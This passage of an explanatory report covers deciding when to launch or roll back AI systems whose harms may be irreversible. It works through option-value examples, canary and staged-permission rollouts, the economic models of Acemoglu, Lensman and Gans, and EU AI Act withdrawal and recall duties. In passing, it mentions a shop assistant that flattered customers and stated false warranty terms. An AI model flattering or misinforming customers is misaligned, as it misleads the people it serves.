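An operator who doubts that a release is safe can also wait and learn more before launching it. Economists first worked out the value of such a delay for environmental decisions, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners could postpone the road and still build it the next year, but they couldn't restore the forest after building it. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

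The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls the missing amount quasi-option value. It is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of doing harm. The harm is a loss of 50 if it is irreversible and 5 if the operator can reverse it. If the operator waits, they learn whether the launch is safe, but the gain falls to 8.

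| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| launch now, harm irreversible | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 | −2 |
| launch now, harm reversible | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 | 7 |
| wait, and launch only if safe | 0.8 × 8 | 6.4 |

The operator should launch now if the harm is reversible and otherwise wait. The decision depends only on reversibility because the chance of harm is the same either way.

Henry's point is easier to see if the irreversible harm is a loss of 20 instead of 50. Launching now is then worth 8 − 4 = 4. An operator who looks only at this average would launch, although waiting is still worth 6.4.

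In practice the operator may not know whether the harm is reversible. If r is the chance that the harm is irreversible, with a loss of 50 in that case, launching now is worth 7 − 9r. This exceeds 6.4 only if r is below about 6.7%, so the operator has to be at least 93% sure that the harm is reversible. Few operators can be that sure, given how many tools Sufi's review moved out of the "restorable" class.

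The result also depends on the cost of delay. If waiting reduced the gain only to 9, waiting would be worth 7.2, more than even the reversible launch. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the economists' conclusion holds more widely than many had recognised. But it can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later.

### Learning by waiting or by use

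The example assumes that the operator can find the fault by waiting. If the fault appears only in use, the operator learns nothing from the delay. When the harm is irreversible, never launching, which is worth zero, is then better than launching fully.

A canary offers a way out. Suppose the operator gives the release to 5% of users first, the canary reveals any fault, and the other 95% get the later, smaller gain if there is none. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, the expected value is

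0.8 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 8) − 0.2 × (0.05 × 50) = 5.98.

This is almost as good as learning the answer by waiting. But if a single action can do all the harm, as with the shared database, the last term becomes 0.2 × 50 and the value falls to −3.52, which makes the canary worse than not launching at all.

One criticism of staged releases is that operators skip this calculation because they think each stage is reversible. Suppose a company withdraws one canary a week and each leaves 40 lasting effects. After a year there are 2,080, a total nobody decided was acceptable, because each review covered only a small stage that seemed easy to undo. AWS tells developers that with versioning and rollback, "any change can be reversed quickly". This is true of the prompts and permissions that its advice covers, but not of the emails an agent sent while using them.

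Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give this worry an economic basis, though they write about whole industries rather than single releases. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that may later prove disastrous. An industry should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster will happen at some point, λ is how quickly it would arrive if so, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck. If η were zero, every industry should switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one. Treating an irreversible step as reversible therefore makes it look worth taking at once.

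In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that the technology will cause one, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Private firms move too fast because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of using language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to reverse even if it later becomes clear that the models harm learning. They also suggest temporarily banning the technology where it could do the most harm if regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry.

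Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that this model lets society learn about harm just by waiting. In Gans's model, people learn only by using the technology, and wider use makes it more likely that they discover a harm. Suppose the benefit is 1, the possible damage is 3, and the future counts for 90% as much as the present. Without learning, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is below 33%. If people can learn from use and then stop, the limit rises to 49%. (The 2024 draft has a sign error in its general condition, so this figure comes from its formula for the payoff.)

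Gans compares how learning changes the best speed of adoption under each assumption. An optimist in this table expects the technology to do more good than harm on average, and a pessimist expects more harm than good.

| How people learn of harm | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| by using the technology | faster | slower for an optimist, can be faster for a pessimist |
| by testing it in a laboratory | no change | slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

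In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of a pause. Gans points out that a laboratory can reveal the direct effects of AI in schools, for example, but not how students and teachers adapt to it over time.

Sam Altman of OpenAI takes a stronger position, quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), that the only way to deal with the risks is to "ship product and learn". His company profits from shipping products, but independent evidence supports the claim that testing misses problems. Most of the upgrade failures that Zhang, Yang and colleagues could date were discovered only after the public release.

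Delaying a rollout can also harm customers. If the shop's current assistant wrongly rejects ten valid repair claims a day and a new version would fix this, a two-week delay leaves 140 customers without a repair. These customers are easy to overlook because they won't appear in any incident report on the new version.

Gans accepts small steps, and so do Acemoglu and Lensman. They disagree about how people learn about harm, and each side's model rests on an assumption about this, not a measurement. How the shop could learn about harm depends on the fault. A rehearsal would have exposed the unreadable orders, but only real customers could have revealed how people react to an assistant that flatters them.

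Guerreiro and colleagues propose a compromise in which a regulator either allows a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, a trial with κ users is certain to reveal something, and a smaller trial with m users does so with probability (m/κ)^α, where α is below 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with κ/4 users has a 50% chance of revealing something. They cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about its risks.

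Their proposal partly answers the criticism that lasting effects accumulate unnoticed, because somebody has to make a full decision after the trial and could also count the lasting effects so far. But some harm appears only in the long run, and Guerreiro and colleagues find trials valuable when the release is reversible, which is often uncertain.

### Staging by power

The operator can limit what a new version may do, as well as how many people it reaches. Limiting what it may do reduces q, the irreversible fraction, instead of s, the share of traffic. The shop could increase its assistant's powers in four steps.

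| Stage | What the assistant may do | What remains if the shop withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | look up orders and report to staff | very little, unless reading uses something up |
| Draft | write emails and refund requests for staff to send | whatever staff sent without noticing a mistake |
| Act with approval | send an email or refund once a person agrees | mistakes that the approver missed |
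| Act alone | send emails and refunds by itself | every irreversible action it took |

During the draft stage, the shop could copy all its customers' questions to the new version while the old one continues to answer them. Google calls this traffic teeing. The shop would compare the new replies with the old ones and then discard them, so it could test the new version on 100% of traffic without emailing any of the new version's mistakes to customers. Checking the new replies against the product catalogue would probably have exposed the false warranty terms.

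Teeing realistically tests only the new version's next message, because customers never answer its replies. Google also warns that copied traffic can affect the live system if the new version shares stored data with it. This stage would not have revealed the shop's unreadable format, because a version that only drafts never saves an order. Some faults appear only once the assistant has the power to cause them, so the shop should still enable each new power for a small share of customers first.

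The shop also has to decide when the assistant is ready for the next stage. Suppose staff approve 300 refunds in a row and all of them are correct. If the true error rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). In general, n actions without a mistake rule out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, as long as the actions are independent and typical of later ones. An error rate of up to 1% may be acceptable for £40 refunds but not for deleting databases. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000 for deletions, the shop would need about 30,000 without a mistake, so it should probably never let the assistant delete databases alone.

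AWS recommends saving an agent's permissions, and the limits above which it must ask a person, as versioned settings alongside its prompts. This makes it easy to move an agent back a stage. But if the shop withdrew the assistant's power to issue refunds last week and today rolls all its settings back to last month's version, the assistant may regain that power. The shop should check permissions separately before each rollback.

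### What the law can withdraw

Legal duties to withdraw an AI system have much the same scope as a rollback. The EU's AI Act places these duties on providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 20* covers high-risk systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. If a provider has reason to believe that such a system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities.

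Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service, or disable it. Both act on the system itself. Article 20 doesn't require the provider to find or repair the emails, payments or decisions the system has already produced.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws. The shop's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk even then.

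National authorities have had their own powers since 2 August 2026. If they find that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, they can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if they set a shorter deadline, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Over three weeks, the service with 1,000 actions a minute would add about 605,000 lasting effects if it ran at full traffic throughout.

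Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider has published the weights, a recall can't remove copies that people choose to keep, as Microsoft found with WizardLM 2.

The Act does make reversibility a condition for testing a high-risk system on real people before marketing it. *Article 60*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the system's decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". A test in which an agent sends unchecked emails to strangers would be hard to reconcile with that condition. Participants can leave at any time and ask the provider to delete their data, but leaving doesn't affect what the provider has already done.

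According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI, even if they were not at fault. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the rules cover products marketed after that date, and a substantial update may bring an older product under them. A manufacturer that rolls back such an update should keep a copy of the withdrawn version and a record of who used it, since a later claim may depend on what that version did.
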